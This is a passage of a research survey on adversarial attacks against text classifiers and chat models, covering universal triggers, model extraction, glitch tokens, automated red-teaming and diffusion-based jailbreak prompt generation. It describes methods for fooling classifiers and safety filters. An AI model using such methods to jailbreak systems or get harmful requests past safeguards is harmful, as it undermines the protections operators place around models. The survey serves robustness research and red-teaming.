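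| Examples under attack | No trigger | Trigger found with data | Trigger found without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| SST, negative | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| SNLI, entailment | 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| SNLI, neutral | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79% | 64% | 66% |
| MRPC, paraphrase | 95% | not given | 45% |
| MRPC, not a paraphrase | 80.9% | not given | 61.6% |

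The SST rows are weak evidence, although their match looks the most impressive. Singla and colleagues write that they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, using the same word list as Wallace and colleagues, but their trigger against positive reviews is "useless endurance useless" without data and "worthless endurance useless" with it. Since "useless" is a sentiment word, part of the drop in accuracy is not model error. The 9.6% is also not comparable to the 29.1% that Wallace and colleagues reached with "zoning tapping fiennes", which contains no sentiment words.

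Even a crude search does well once sentiment words are available. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the gradient search on SST and found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. They also drew triggers at random and kept the one that raised the loss most, "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut accuracy to 11.3%. Writing "bad bad bad" cut it to 37.8%. Because random search came within three points of the gradient search, a tie between two gradient searches is weak evidence about the value of real data. The gradient mattered more on negative reviews, where gradient search cut accuracy to 9.3% and random search cut it to 20.3%.

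SNLI is a better test. Both searches found "nobody" for entailment pairs and "spacecraft" for neutral ones. "Nobody" might be read as negating the hypothesis that follows it, but that reading does not apply to "cats", "zebras" or "mars", each of which also reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment to below 1%. Some of these words came from impressions of the hypothesis alone.

Neither method worked well on contradiction pairs, where accuracy stayed between 64% and 68% for every trigger listed. Wallace and colleagues had also found these pairs hard to attack, and suspected that SNLI models answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. If so, a fixed trigger can do little to push a pair towards entailment, because it is not chosen to match the words in that pair. The effect of a word here depends on its context, and real data did not help either.

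On MRPC, Singla and colleagues attacked ALBERT, a compact relative of the language model BERT. They write that their triggers reduced accuracy by more than 70% for both classes, but their table shows it falling from 95% to 45% for one class (50 percentage points, or 53% of the starting value) and from 80.9% to 61.6% for the other (19 points, or 24%). There is also no data-dependent trigger for comparison on MRPC, so only the SST and SNLI results support the claim that MINIMAL matches the older method.

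Singla and colleagues then tested the triggers on models that were not used in the search. They found the sentiment triggers using a model with word2vec embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, and tested them on a model with ELMo embeddings, which change with the sentence. The data-free triggers cut the ELMo model's accuracy from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones. Some of this transfer can be explained without a shared flaw, because "useless" has the same meaning in both models.

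Transfer on SNLI was strong for entailment and inconsistent for the other classes. "Nobody" reduced the second inference model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.18%. "Orangutan" cut ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs to 12%, but lowered the second model's only from 80% to 75%. Triggers found with data sometimes transferred poorly too. "Whatsoever" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.6% for ESIM but only to 43% for the second model.

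### Dataset artefacts

To explain why impressions work, Singla and colleagues asked what sort of words end up in them. They used two measures. The first is the entropy of the class *Y* given a word *X*:

$$H(Y\mid X)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(Y=k\mid X)\,\log_2 p(Y=k\mid X).$$

It is low when a word appears almost only with one class. The second is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which identifies that class:

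$$\mathrm{PMI}(word,class)=\log\frac{p(word,\,class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}.$$

Suppose three classes are equally common, and a word occurs with contradiction 90% of the time and with each of the other two classes 5% of the time. Its entropy is 0.57 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for a word spread evenly over the classes. With natural logarithms, its PMI is 0.99 with contradiction and −1.90 with entailment. Rare words can get extreme values by chance, so researchers add a constant to the counts before computing PMI.

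On all three datasets, the words in class impressions had lower entropy than words drawn at random. Their PMI with their own class also tended to be high. For contradiction, the examples "naked", "sleeping" and "tv" all ranked above the 99.9th percentile, but the average over all words in that class's impressions was the 68th. The averages for the other classes and datasets lay between the 69th and the 82nd. Words picked without regard to class would average about the 50th, so impression words are associated with their class, though many not strongly.

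In SNLI, the association comes from how the crowd workers wrote their hypotheses. A worker could quickly contradict a caption about people doing something by writing that nobody is there, or that they are asleep. Such habits leave annotation artefacts, words that predict the label without bearing on the relation between the two sentences. Singla and colleagues cite earlier findings that a classifier shown only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right. Training on this data therefore encourages a model to use the artefacts, and a trigger adds one to the input.

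Two experiments test this explanation. Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and took the words with the highest PMI for contradiction. When they put "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of hypotheses from entailment pairs, a model's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. Anyone who has the dataset can make this attack by counting words, without any model. MINIMAL uses the model without the dataset. Singla and colleagues conclude that an attacker can use either the dataset or the model, since both contain the same artefacts.

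Singla and colleagues ran the second experiment by taking the first word of each class impression and putting it in front of real examples of another class. According to their table, words from contradiction impressions cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to between 2% and 9%, and words from neutral impressions cut it below 1%. Nothing pushed accuracy on contradiction pairs below 65%. (Their discussion has the direction reversed and credits entailment words with breaking contradiction pairs. The starting accuracy of 91% belongs to entailment, and the main results also point that way.)

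Dataset artefacts explain less of the triggers' success outside SNLI. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, with triggers that contained a planted answer and were meant to make the model return it. For "where" questions with the planted answer "new york", the searched trigger succeeded 42.9% of the time. Surrounding the answer with high-PMI words succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the answer alone, so the searched triggers exploit something that word counts don't capture. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the "where" trigger worked every time, which suggests that the models were picking whatever looked like an answer of the right type.

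### One example and many noisy copies

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, argue that class impressions speed up the search but are not necessary. Their Data-Free Adjusted Gradient attack (DFAG) needs a single text that does not belong to the target class, which an attacker could write by hand. In their experiments, however, they took the first suitable item from the test data, so the attack they tested used one real example.

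The gradient at one text can be erratic, because a tiny change in the input sometimes changes it completely. DFAG therefore makes ten artificial copies of the text and trigger in embedding space and averages the gradients over them. If *e* holds the embeddings, the Smooth variant adds random noise to each copy,

$$e_i=e+\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\quad \sigma=0.01,$$

and the Integrated variant spaces the copies evenly along the line from zero to *e*, so that *e*ᵢ = (*i*/10)·*e*. The rest is the search of Wallace and colleagues, with at most ten rounds.

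Li and colleagues compared this with the data-dependent search on SST, Yelp reviews and AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic. Their classifiers used an LSTM, which reads a text one word after another; a CNN, which scans it in short windows; or a self-attention layer, the building block of today's language models, which relates every word to every other. Each classifier started either from scratch or from embeddings pretrained on large text collections, using GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector, or BERT, which computes vectors in context. Each cell below gives the ASR of the data-dependent search, then that of the better DFAG variant.

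| Dataset and embeddings | LSTM | CNN | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, none | 53% / 53% | 100% / 100% | 43% / 43% |
| SST, GloVe | 43% / 44% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| SST, BERT | 43% / 25% | 25% / 20% | 16% / 15% |
| Yelp, none | 55% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 15% / 15% |
| Yelp, GloVe | 81% / 89% | 91% / 37% | 97% / 97% |
| Yelp, BERT | 16% / 14% | 24% / 14% | 10% / 7% |
| AG-News, none | 30% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 1% |
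| AG-News, GloVe | 30% / 18% | 88% / 91% | 0% / 0% |
| AG-News, BERT | 0% / 0% | 4% / 6% | 0% / 0% |

When models with FastText, another set of fixed embeddings, are also counted, the data-dependent attack had some success in 33 settings, and DFAG reached at least half of that attack's ASR in 31 of them. This count somewhat overstates DFAG's performance because it uses the better variant in each setting, and the variants' results can differ widely. Against the plain CNN on SST, Integrated succeeded on every review and Smooth on none. Against the plain CNN on Yelp, both variants failed completely, while the data-dependent trigger succeeded every time. Real data therefore still makes the attack more reliable. In some cases, however, the data-dependent attack did worse than DFAG, as with the plain LSTM on Yelp, which means that its search had missed a much better trigger.

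Among the models trained from scratch, self-attention was the most robust on all three datasets and the CNN was the least. Li and colleagues connect this difference to artefacts in the training data. On AG-News, the triggers towards "Business" included "quickinfo", which appeared 1,813 times in the training data, always in business items, and "hellip", the web code for an ellipsis. The effective triggers for the LSTM and CNN models were mostly artefacts like these, while those for self-attention models contained words only weakly related to the target class. On SST, the five words with the highest PMI had no effect on the self-attention model but had an ASR between 10% and 50% on the CNN.

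The advantage disappears when a self-attention layer sits on GloVe or FastText embeddings, where triggers succeeded on 97% to 100% of SST and Yelp reviews, so the architecture alone can't explain it. The embeddings also affected transfer. On Yelp, triggers built on an LSTM with FastText kept 80% of the effect of a direct attack when used on a CNN with FastText, but none when used on a CNN with GloVe. On SST, the same switch reduced the effect by only 9%. The sentiment results also have the weakness seen in MINIMAL. Li and colleagues say they filtered out sentiment words, but "Horrible" and "inedible" are among their Yelp triggers.

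### Access and model size

DFAG needs white-box access, as MINIMAL does. Singla and colleagues write that they need only the embedding layer and the model's outputs, but computing the gradient at the embedding layer requires backpropagation through every later layer. Their motivating example is Google's sentiment service, which returns only scores. Attacking it would require a surrogate model, and training one requires data again unless someone has already published a suitable model.

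The classifiers were also small, even for 2021, and the results are weaker for those most like modern language models. With frozen BERT embeddings, no trigger in the DFAG experiments exceeded 43%, and no data-free one exceeded 25%. ALBERT kept much more of its accuracy than the sentiment models did. These comparisons involve different tasks, so they are only weak evidence that such triggers are less effective against transformers (networks built from many self-attention layers). GCG's success against chat models shows that transformers are not generally immune, though its suffixes are much longer.

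### Under-trained tokens in language models

For large language models, researchers have mostly used the weights to search instead for single tokens that the model cannot process properly. Developers build a model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often on different data. A string that is common in the tokeniser's data may therefore get its own token but hardly ever appear in the model's training data. A well-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in the GPT-2 tokeniser. Researchers call such a token a glitch token because models asked to repeat it may produce a different word or garbled text.

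Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, locate these tokens from the embeddings. Many models have separate embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them. If a token never appears in training, its input embedding receives no gradient, while weight decay, a routine step that shrinks weights, pulls it towards zero. An unusually short input embedding is therefore suspicious. When a model uses one matrix for both purposes, they rely on the prediction side. Every training step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the correct answer, so tokens that are never correct all drift the same way. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, call the result *u*, and rank every token *i* by its cosine distance from it:

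$$C_i=1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

They then prompt the model to repeat each of the 2% most suspicious tokens, and confirm a token if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. Testing only this shortlist finds most of the tokens that testing the full vocabulary would. On OLMo, a model with public training data, they tested all 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the shortlist of 993.

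Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokeniser and the model on the same data, had only 10, whereas Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161. In StarCoder2, a model for code, several came from a single document in the tokeniser's training data. The method is limited because it depends on how the developers applied weight decay, which they often don't document, and because it needs a few known unused tokens when the two embedding matrices are the same.

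The results also carried over to some closed models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokeniser with several open models, and Land and Bartolo found that all OpenAI models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens they had found in those open models. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, they guessed candidate tokens from the published tokeniser and confirmed some. None of these worked on the Claude 3 models, for which Anthropic had apparently changed the tokeniser.

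*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) returns to gradients. It prompts the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. It then uses HotFlip's linear estimate to search for tokens that raise this entropy, considering only the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current one. The estimate is less reliable for more distant embeddings, and results were considerably worse without this restriction. Averaged over ten models, 980 of the first 2,000 tokens tested were glitches, against 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking. The advantage was largest on models with few glitch tokens, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat (532 against 186), but the simpler ranking did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B. *GlitchMiner* is data-free, but it has to run the model throughout the search.

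*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) describes a method that never runs the model. It uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the output matrix, then scores tokens by how they lie along those directions. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it picked out a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch. One known case doesn't show how many others the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

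The newest work tests behaviour instead of weights and reports much higher failure rates. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens. This definition of failure is far looser than earlier ones, so the higher rates do not mean that the problem has grown since 2024. For 15% to 29% of the failing tokens, the models failed only at counting characters. The rate also depends on more than the tokeniser, since Llama-3.1-8B failed on 17.2% of the vocabulary and the 70B version, with the same tokens, failed on 12.4%.

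The evidence for closed models is thinner. Tang and colleagues state that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5, but in the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* by Hruss (2026), the prompt refers to text that never follows, and the model invents it. Hruss attributes this to the model completing an unfinished prompt, which requires no faulty token.

Tang and colleagues also show that the token, rather than the text, is usually at fault. Their repair gives the model the same characters as a different sequence of tokens, chosen by testing, and it fixed 85% of the failing tokens. They then inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of these requests without the repair and 6.1% with it. The characters were identical in both runs, so the 17-point difference comes from how the tokeniser split them. An operator can apply the repair without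 changing any weights, but has to rebuild the list of substitutions whenever the model or its tokeniser changes.

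## Attacks prepared without querying the target model

Data-free trigger searches such as MINIMAL need the target's weights, which the owner of a hosted service keeps private. Someone attacking such a service may lack real examples of the task, the ability to query the target, access to its weights, or any combination of these. "Data-free" and "query-free" are independent properties of an attack. For example, an attacker may have a labelled dataset but no way to send a test input, or an account with the service but no data.

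*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) draws similar distinctions for attacks on image classifiers. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker can query the target interactively, how much the target returns (a bare label or confidence scores), how much data the attacker has and how good it is, and whether pretrained models are available. The table below is a simpler version for text and assumes that the attacker already has the text they want to alter.

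| Attack | Real examples of the task | Queries while preparing | Target's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers from class impressions (MINIMAL) | None | None to a remote service | Yes |
| Copying the target with random words | None | Tens of thousands or more | No |
| Copying it with public text, then attacking the copy | None, but text from a similar domain helps | Thousands or more | No |
| Clustering the texts under attack (VDBA) | Unlabelled texts | None | No |
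| Writing a new second half (Q-faker) | Labelled, from another dataset | None | No |
| Ranking words with a small proxy | Labelled training set | None | No |
| Swapping synonyms against several surrogates (SEP-Attack) | Classifiers already trained for the task | None | No |

The attacks that use neither queries nor weights all make up for it with text from the task, or from something close to it.

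### Copying the target and attacking the copy

An attacker who can query a service but has no data can train a copy of it, which is called model extraction. The attacker sends texts to the target, records the answers and trains a model on the pairs. The attacker can then run any white-box method on the copy and send the resulting texts to the target. The operator may notice the stream of odd queries.

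The queries used to copy a model need not make sense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT for four tasks and tried to copy each fine-tuned model, starting from the same public BERT. Some of their queries were words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary, and others were real Wikipedia text. Tasks with two-part inputs also needed a simple rule. For MNLI, an inference dataset like SNLI, they made each hypothesis by replacing three words of the premise with random ones. The paper reports accuracy for every task except SQuAD, where it reports F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

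| Task | Queries | Target | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI, inference | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD, finding answers | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| BoolQ, yes-no questions | 9,427 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |

The sentiment copy is nearly as good as the original. The BoolQ copy is much less impressive, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With fifty times as many queries, the BoolQ copy reached 72.7%, at an estimated cost of about $500.

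However, an attacker needs a copy that matches its target on adversarial inputs, not just one that is accurate on ordinary text. Adversarial inputs are often strange, and the copies were much less faithful on strange inputs. The SQuAD copy trained on random-word questions agreed with its target at only 50.5 F1 on new questions of that kind. This is partly because answers to nonsense are arbitrary. Five targets that differed only in their random seed agreed with one another at 41.2 F1 on such questions.

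He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) attacked their copies, which Krishna and colleagues had not done. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, they copied BERT classifiers for Trustpilot reviews, Yelp reviews, AG-News and blog posts by querying them with Amazon reviews or newspaper articles and training on the answers. They used each copy's gradients to find the most influential words in a text, and put typos in those words. One set of copies used as many queries as the target had training items, which would have cost about seven dollars for the blog classifier. When the texts were altered using these copies, the targets misclassified 35.5% of them on Yelp, 47.5% on AG-News, 48.6% on Trustpilot and 64.9% on the blogs.

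The researchers also ran three older attacks on the copies, and these transferred less well, at 16% to 28% outside the blog dataset. The comparison doesn't show how much gradients help, because the older attacks also change the text in different ways. The Trustpilot figure may also be too high, because the target misclassified 14.5% of test reviews without any attack and He and colleagues do not mention excluding those reviews.

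A more accurate copy is not necessarily a better surrogate. On AG-News, He and colleagues copied six targets into the same small BERT, and every copy scored between 89.3% and 90.5%. But the attack succeeded on 47.5% of texts when the target was also a small BERT and on 27.7% when it was a large RoBERTa. When the service returned only labels and no confidence scores, the copies lost less than three points of accuracy, but transfer fell by 8 to 15 points. The target's own accuracy was unaffected. Krishna and colleagues had concluded that hiding the scores is no defence against copying. It does seem a weak one, but it is more useful against the attack that follows the copying.

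### Clustering the texts under attack

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, assume that the attacker has only a collection of unlabelled texts to alter. Their Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack (VDBA) computes an embedding for each text with a public model, sorts the embeddings into two clusters, and trains a surrogate model using the cluster numbers as labels. VDBA then splits each cluster again and trains more surrogates, eight in all by the researchers' count, because a text near one surrogate's decision boundary may be far from another's.

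The method assumes that changes that hide an image's broad class from a classifier also hide its narrower class. If an attacker alters a picture of a corgi until a classifier no longer labels it a dog, a finer classifier should no longer label it a corgi. The surrogate therefore only has to learn a broad distinction.

VDBA runs five published attacks against every surrogate. It discards candidates that lower the surrogate's confidence by less than 0.35, or whose embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.85 with the original's. Among the rest, it picks the one with the highest score

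$$s = 3\,\big(p(x)-p(\tilde x)\big)+\cos\big(e(x),e(\tilde x)\big),$$

where *p* is the surrogate's confidence in the original class and *e* the embedding. A candidate with a drop of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 2.40, and beats one with a drop of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.98, which scores 2.18. The target receives only the winner.

The table lists VDBA's ASR first, then the ASR of the best of eight other attacks, which could query the target about 35 times per text. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

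| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST, five grades of sentiment | 52.1% / 46.1% | 45.0% / 41.5% |
| Emotion, six emotions in tweets | 43.2% / 40.6% | 42.1% / 37.7% |
| AG-News, four topics | 46.3% / 43.7% | 41.5% / 39.8% |
| TREC6, six types of question | 42.8% / 38.8% | 43.6% / 39.8% |

The 52.08% that the abstract calls an "improvement" is the attack success rate (ASR) itself, and the lead over the best rival is at most six percentage points. Adversarial training on examples from the same five attacks reduced the ASR on a BERT classifier from 49.81% to 22.27% on SST.

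The clustering may account for little of this success. With five texts instead of 2,210, VDBA still reached 45.27% against DistilBERT on SST, and five texts can hardly teach a classifier to recognize sentiment. The paper's formal definition counts any change in the target's prediction as a success, even one from "positive" to "very positive". The rate also varied with the target's labels. Altered SST texts succeeded 85.68% of the time against a RoBERTa model with 28 emotion labels, but only 19.37% against a model with six question types. Classifiers with many similar labels may change their answer after almost any rewording. Wang and colleagues do not report a control with random word swaps of the same size, which would show how much the surrogates add. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also uses a surrogate with coarse labels from clustering, so the same control would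 be useful there.

It is also uncertain whether VDBA's texts keep their meaning. The average similarity was about 0.95, but it was calculated from embeddings, and no human readers judged the texts. One of the five attacks replaces words with ones that BERT predicts from context, and Chen and colleagues found that most samples from this kind of attack were invalid.

### Writing a new second half

Na, Choi and Lee (2025) use a text generator as the surrogate in *Q-FAKER*. They add one classification layer to GPT-2 and train only that layer, about a thousand parameters, on labelled data for the same task from a different source. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on one collection of emails, they train the layer on a different collection.

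Q-faker keeps the first half of a text and generates the rest. Before each new token, it computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to GPT-2's stored internal states and shifts those states towards a wrong classification, ten times over. This changes GPT-2's distribution over the next token from *p* to *p̃*, and Q-faker samples from a blend of the two:

$$p_{\text{blend}}(x)\;\propto\;p(x)^{1-\lambda}\,\tilde p(x)^{\lambda},\qquad \lambda=0.97.$$

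The target sees one finished text, and there is no second attempt.

The targets were BERT classifiers for eight datasets from Advbench, a security benchmark unrelated to the AdvBench of Zou and colleagues. Q-faker succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets of sensitive company information (EDENCE and FAS), but only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. The spam messages average over 300 words and the company texts under 30, so half a spam message probably still contains plenty of evidence that it is spam.

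No baseline exceeded 10% on those four datasets, but the comparison was unfair to the baselines because Na and colleagues allowed them ten queries per text. TextFooler, for example, begins by deleting words one at a time to see which matter, so it runs out of queries before it has tested every word in an average EDENCE sentence, which has 22. Suya and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison, in which a new attack beats older ones under conditions that the older ones were not designed for. Na and colleagues report a fairer test in their appendix. They let the baselines query a BERT source model without limit, then sent the resulting texts to a CNN. Q-faker reached 64.6% on FAS, against 33.8% for the best baseline. On HSOL, a toxicity dataset, it tied with BERT-Attack at 49.4%.

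Replacing half of a text can change its meaning. Four people rated 50 pairs from each of two datasets at about 3.8 out of 5 for meaning preservation. On FAS, they gave the correct label to 84% of the originals and 82% of the rewritten texts, which suggests that rewriting usually preserves the label. EDENCE, where the attack did best, had no such check. In the paper's example from that dataset, a sentence placing two people in "enrons office of the chairman" becomes one placing them in "the same enrons group". If the office was the sensitive detail, a classifier would be right to change its answer. On a toxicity dataset, the strength of the steering (λ) had little effect on the ASR, while keeping less of the original raised the ASR and sharply lowered the similarity. Much of the attack's success may therefore come from discarding text.

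### Small proxies for large models

A surrogate can also reduce the resources needed for testing. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) tested large language models in Polish, for which they knew of no dataset comparable to AdvGLUE. They fine-tuned a small Polish RoBERTa as the proxy for each task and used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to rank the words in the test items. They then altered up to ten of the top-ranked words, for instance with keyboard slips, missing accents or text-recognition errors. The large models classified the original and altered texts without further training, and only items that a model had first classified correctly counted towards its attack success rate.

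On a cyberbullying dataset, scanning errors changed 48.8% of correct answers to wrong ones for Bielik, a Polish model, 36.8% for Mistral-7B and 23.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. On reviews of hotels and medical services, no alteration succeeded against Mistral more than 3.2% of the time. The researchers treat a success rate above 5% as a warning to developers.

Scanning errors fooled the proxy on only about 2% of the cyberbullying items. The large models were much easier to fool, so a flaw they share with the proxy is unlikely to explain the attack's success. The proxy was used to find the important words, and altering the words it ranked highest did more damage than altering random ones.

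Some of the other scores mean little. On a two-label dataset of contract clauses, the three large models were right 45% to 54% of the time before any alteration, which is about chance. Llama then lost 21.9% of its correct answers when accents were missing, but many of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Removing accents can also change the meaning of Polish words, as when "kąt" (angle) becomes "kat" (executioner). Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that damage to key words may make a text unintelligible to people too. For Bangla, *destroR* (2025) combines a similar ranking and word-swap method with paraphrasing and back-translation, which rewrite whole sentences.

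### Is this a realistic attacker?

Some attackers get only one try. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to pass a victim's classifier without its author being able to query that classifier. More often, an attacker gets some feedback from the target. Someone whose post disappears from a forum has in effect received a label, even if, as Na and colleagues argue, outsiders rarely see a model's own output. A strictly query-free test therefore understates what many attackers can do if they are willing to be noticed.

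How practical extraction is depends on the service's query limits. Wang and colleagues justify their query-free setting by citing a ChatGPT model limited to 50 messages a day. At that rate, the 7,098 queries for the blog classifier would take 142 days, whereas a pay-per-query service would answer them for a few dollars.

The number of attempts during the attack also matters. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms to lower the confidence of several surrogates at once. It repeats this with different weights on the surrogates, since the attacker cannot know which one resembles the target. The preparation needs no queries, but the attack sends several candidates to the target and counts as a success if any of them works. A spammer can easily send several candidates, but for an attacker whose account closes after one failure, the relevant figure would be the success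 rate of a single candidate.

### From classifiers to chat models

Two of these attacks also worked on language models used as classifiers. VDBA changed 35.37% of GPT-4o's answers on SST and 27.65% on Emotion, compared with 20.23% and 16.15% for the best available baseline. Q-faker succeeded on 42% to 44% of HSOL texts against LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, but on only 8.8% against DeepSeek-7B. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

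All of these studies tested models on choosing a label, and none measured whether a model would refuse a harmful request. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that typos which mislead a model about sentiment might also get a harmful request past its safeguards, but they did not test this. Na and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a separate field of research. The surrogate method also applies to chat models, since an attacker can train a surrogate on their responses.

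The classifier results apply more directly to the filters that some operators place in front of a chat model, because these filters also assign labels. An attacker who gets an altered prompt past the filter still needs the chat model to interpret the prompt correctly and comply.

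## Sampling adversarial prompts from a generative model

A judge can assess a chat model's response to any prompt, so testers can let another model write the prompts.

### Language models that write the tests

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. The question writer was given only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, with no examples. It wrote half a million different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The classifier rated only 2.3% of the questions themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the questions that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset.

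Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model when its questions drew offensive replies. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?", so the higher rate mostly reflected one weakness found repeatedly. The classifier also limits what such a test can find. They had trained theirs on labelled conversations with human testers, so only the questions were produced without real data.

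Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for the prompt *x* and the output *o* together, by maximising

$$\phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p(o\mid x).$$

*φ* scores how well the pair fits the behaviour the tester wants to find, and the second term favours outputs that the model would produce. For example, a tester can ask for a French prompt with an English continuation without choosing either text in advance. One result on GPT-2 was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which the model continued with "is of the poor".

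The search changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output, and shortlists candidates with a gradient estimate like HotFlip's. For an output token, that gradient reflects the token's effect on later tokens but not its own probability, so Jones and colleagues compute that probability exactly. In their tests, AutoPrompt, which lacks this correction, never found a non-toxic prompt with a toxic continuation, while their method found such prompts reliably. Their method needs the model's weights, and many of the prompts it produces are gibberish.

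### Trained attackers

A tester can train a model to write attacks instead of running a new search for each goal. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target model's responses, and trained a second model, the investigator, to predict the prompt from the response. They then gave the investigator harmful responses to elicit and trained it to prefer whichever of two prompts made the target more likely to produce the response. The investigator tended to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence, so they added training rounds that penalised prompts similar to those from earlier rounds.

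With 25 attempts per behaviour, the investigator succeeded on all 50 AdvBench behaviours tested against Llama-3.1-8B, the target it had trained on. Some of its prompts also worked on closed models, but this transfer seems to have depended on the training data. The ordinary prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include people's own jailbreak attempts. When Li and colleagues replaced WildChat with synthetic conversations from UltraChat, success on Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 100%. Success fell from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 16% to 8% on GPT-4o when the prompt was in the user's message. Part of the transfer may therefore have come from attacks that people had already written.

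OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published effort of this kind. It trained an attacker and a group of defending models against each other, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker mainly practised prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page, email or file divert an agent from its user's task. It could query the defender before submitting an attack. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, much as DeepMind's question writer had.

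On scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 far more often than the human competitors had. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time in the same kind of scenario. A different attacker might do better, since GPT-Red generated both the training attacks and the test attacks. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may think of scenarios and classes of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

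People still had to supply GPT-Red's goals and environments. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a system that needs only a goal stated in words. A language model turns the goal into varied starting points for attacks and a rubric for judging them, so the same procedure also works for goals absent from training.

### Sampling a prompt for a given response

Most chat models are autoregressive, which means that they generate each token based on the tokens before it. They model *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a response *y* given a prompt *x*. An attacker wants prompts that lead to a chosen response, so the useful distribution is *p*(*x* | *y*). In principle, a model pretrained on ordinary text also determines *p*(*x* | *y*), because it assigns probabilities to prompts as well as responses. But it can't sample from *p*(*x* | *y*) directly, because it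 generates the prompt before the response.

A diffusion language model can fill in text in any order. Its developers hide random tokens throughout a text and train the model to restore them from the tokens that remain on both sides. To write something new, the model starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several steps. It thereby learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses, *p*(*x*, *y*). Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, hold the response fixed at a harmful target *y*\* and let the model fill in the prompt. They call this inpainting, after the technique of restoring a missing part of an image. If *q* is the distribution of natural text, then

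$$p_\theta(x\mid y^\star)=\frac{p_\theta(x,y^\star)}{p_\theta(y^\star)}\approx q(x\mid y^\star).$$

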